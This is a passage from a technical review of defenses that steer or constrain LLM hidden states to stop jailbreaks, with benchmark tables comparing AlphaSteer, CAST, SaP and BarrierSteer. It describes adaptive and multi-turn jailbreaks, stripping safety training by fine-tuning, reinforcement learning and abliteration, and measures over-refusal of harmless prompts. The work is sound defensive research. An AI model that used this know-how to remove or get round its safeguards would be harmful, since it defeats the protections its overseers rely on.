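| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.0% / 67.1 | 20.6% / 77.6 | 24.7% / 63.8 |
| r added to every prompt | 100% / 29.1 | 100% / 19.7 | 99.4% / 2.4 |
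| CAST | 80.6% / 30.2 | 67.3% / 30.1 | 73.0% / 25.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9% / 67.3 | 97.3% / 75.9 | 98.2% / 62.4 |

CAST scored zero on both mathematics benchmarks with all three models, apparently because its detector misclassified the problems as harmful prompts. AlphaSteer barely reduced usefulness in these tests. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which proposes a competing method that sets the steering strength for each token, reports a worse tradeoff for AlphaSteer, especially on Qwen2.5-7B.

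### Formal constraints on hidden states

Some methods define a safe region of hidden states and keep the model inside it. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) presents SaP, in which the region is a polytope. A small network turns the hidden state into a vector of features f, and the state counts as safe if φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for every constraint k. Training sets the vectors φₖ and the limits ξₖ from examples labeled safe or unsafe. When a hidden state falls outside the region, SaP looks for the nearest state inside and lets the model continue from there.

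If the program solves this problem exactly, the corrected state provably satisfies every constraint. But Chen and colleagues take only a few approximate steps, and their constraints are learned. These constraints classified between 84 and 91 percent of test examples correctly, depending on the model. In the two-dimensional example, a learned constraint might require the second coordinate to be at most 1. The disguised prompt at (1, 0.1) already satisfies it, so the program would leave that prompt unchanged. *LiSeCo* (2024) proves that its method keeps hidden states in a permitted region, but acknowledges that the method is "only as good as the probes" that define the region.

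*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) allows curved boundaries. It trains a function b to be positive for safe hidden states and negative for unsafe ones, and borrows a rule from control theory that b's rate of change must be at least −αb. The closer a safe state gets to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach, so it never crosses. If a state is already on the unsafe side, b has to rise. With b = −1 and α = 0.01, the value in the main experiments, the rule requires a rise of only 0.01 at the next token. The required rise shrinks as b nears zero, so a state that only just met the rule would still have b at about −0.37 after 100 tokens.

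Tran and colleagues' theorem assumes that b is smooth, which b is designed to be. It also assumes that a straight-line approximation describes how the hidden state changes from one token to the next, which is more doubtful because a single word can change the meaning of a sentence. The result concerns hidden states, so it applies to the text only if b separates harmful text from harmless text, a condition they state themselves.

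They trained the constraints on nine kinds of attack, then tested them on new harmful requests and on an adaptive attack left out of training. The table shows attack success rates.

| Model | Attack | No steering | SaP | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Fixed | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| | Adaptive | 70% | 67% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | Fixed | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% |
| | Adaptive | 74% | 70% | 20% |
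| Llama-2-7B | Fixed | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% |
| | Adaptive | 72% | 76% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Fixed | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% |
| | Adaptive | 62% | 63% | 25% |

SaP gave almost no protection against the adaptive attack. BarrierSteer did much better on three models, but on Gemma it blocked every fixed attack and still failed against the adaptive one 53 percent of the time. Stronger steering improves protection but also makes the model refuse more harmless prompts. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising α to 0.1 halved the adaptive attack's success rate to 13 percent but increased refusals of harmless test prompts from 29 to 60 percent. Even at the lower setting, that model's accuracy on math word problems fell from 24.9 to 13.0 percent.

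*TRACE* (2026) describes NBF-LLM, a barrier for whole conversations that filters out any turn it predicts will lead somewhere unsafe. Its developers trained it on four kinds of multi-turn attack against GPT-3.5 Turbo, so its effectiveness also depends on how closely future attacks resemble known ones.

### Collateral damage near the repaired prompt

General benchmarks are a poor test of how a repair affects harmless prompts that resemble the repaired one. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured this effect directly in *PatchBench*. They ran eight open models on 15,314 jailbreak prompts and selected 50 failures per model in which it gave usable harmful help.

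They then applied four steering methods to four of the models and tested each failure with 30 prompts. The 20 harmful prompts were the original and 19 variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings. The other ten were harmless but shared the original's structure or alarming words. For the embezzlement question, these might be "How do I request a loan from my employer?" and "How do auditors detect embezzlement?"

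The table gives averages over the four models. General knowledge is the change in accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. AdaSteer adjusts two vectors for each prompt, one that promotes refusal and one that counteracts it.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts not refused | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.4% | 98.4% | – |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 90.2% | 51.5% | −16.5 points |
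| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% | −6.0 |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% | −7.0 |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.3% | −1.3 |

The averages don't show how much the models differed. With AlphaSteer, three models still answered 94 to 96 percent of the harmless prompts, but Llama-3.1-8B answered only 73.8 percent, down from 97.1. It mostly refused prompts that shared the structure of the harmful one. Sheng and colleagues had found almost no such loss when they tested the same model on a standard set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. PatchBench's prompts are closer to the actual failures, so their hidden states probably extend further outside the sampled harmless directions, like the prompt at (2, 1).

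CAST lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by only 0.07 points, but it cut the share of harmless prompts that Llama answered by 26.3 points. An engineer who checked only MMLU would have missed the second drop. CAST's losses on MMLU were small, but its mathematics scores in the AlphaSteer tests were zero, which suggests that its side effects depend heavily on how engineers tune the detector.

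Every method let some harmful variants through, even though these were simple rewordings rather than adaptive attacks. A point guarantee would cover only the original prompt, one of the 20 harmful prompts in each test. Researchers could use PatchBench to test how a guaranteed repair performs on the other 19 and on the ten harmless prompts, but Canesse and colleagues tested only steering.

### Restoring refusals in a compromised model

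If someone has removed a model's safety training, steering might bring the refusals back. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, tried this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compromised each model in three ways:

- fine-tuning on harmful answers to 64 requests
- reinforcement learning on 64 requests, with another model rewarding harmful answers
- abliteration, which edits the weights so that they no longer write anything along the refusal direction

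All three produced models that scored close to the maximum of 5 for harmfulness. For each prompt, Kabir and Tiganj then measured how far the original model's hidden state extended along the refusal direction v, a vector of length 1, and moved the compromised model's state toward that value:

h′ = h + λ(h_original · v − h · v)v.

If the original model has a value of 3 and the compromised one 0.5, a patch with λ = 1 adds 2.5v. The experiments covered different layers and strengths, and used random directions as a control.

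The patch restored refusals strongly after abliteration, partly after reinforcement learning and essentially not at all after fine-tuning. The first result is expected because the patch puts back what abliteration removed. Fine-tuning changed the hidden states much more broadly. The patch failed even on the fine-tuned Qwen, which still solved 74.6 percent of math word problems, down from 83.8. The fine-tuned Llama, whose accuracy on the same problems fell from 76.9 to 2.4 percent, may have been too badly damaged for any simple repair.

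Asking the model to consider safety before answering sometimes made it less harmful. After reinforcement learning, the request lowered harmfulness from 5.0 to 1.0 in Qwen and to 2.7 in Llama. In the fine-tuned models, it lowered harmfulness from 4.9 to 2.5 in Llama but only from 4.8 to 4.1 in Qwen, so Kabir and Tiganj's statement that the fine-tuned models hardly responded is true only of Qwen.

The experiment is more useful as a diagnosis than as a repair. The patch needs the original model's hidden state for every prompt, and anyone who has the original model could use that model instead. Kabir and Tiganj also trained each compromised model only once, so another run might give different results.

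### Steering compared with changing the weights

As with fine-tuning, the engineer can establish a point guarantee for a steered model by running it on every listed prompt, but the guarantee also depends on the steering code. If she also repairs the output head of a steered model, she has to compute the repair with steering on, because steering changes the hidden states used in the repair's inequalities.

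Steering is easier to reverse than weight editing. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes weight editing as permanent and steering as temporary. An operator can turn steering off for one customer or change its strength between requests. The operator can also undo a weight repair by loading the old weights, but this changes the model for everyone who uses that copy.

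A repaired model usually takes no more computation to run than the original. Adding a fixed vector takes almost no extra computation either, but AlphaSteer has to multiply the hidden state by a matrix in each steered layer. For a model like Llama-3.1-8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, steering 16 of the 32 layers adds about 270 million multiplications per token, or roughly 3 percent. On Qwen2-1.5B, BarrierSteer took 2.4 milliseconds for each token it corrected, and SaP took 191 milliseconds. If every token of a 200-token response needed correcting, BarrierSteer would add about half a second and SaP would add 38 seconds.

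Users of a hosted model can't switch off either kind of patch. Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the steering code, whereas a repair to the weights comes with the download. A developer can build a fixed steering vector into the model as a constant added to one layer's output, but this makes the steering only slightly harder to remove.

Abliteration, which Arditi and colleagues introduced as an attack, needs neither training nor examples of harmful answers. After abliteration, Qwen 7B complied with 79.2 percent of the harmful requests in a standard benchmark, up from 7.0 percent. Abliteration would also void the certificate of a repaired output head, because it changes the hidden states.
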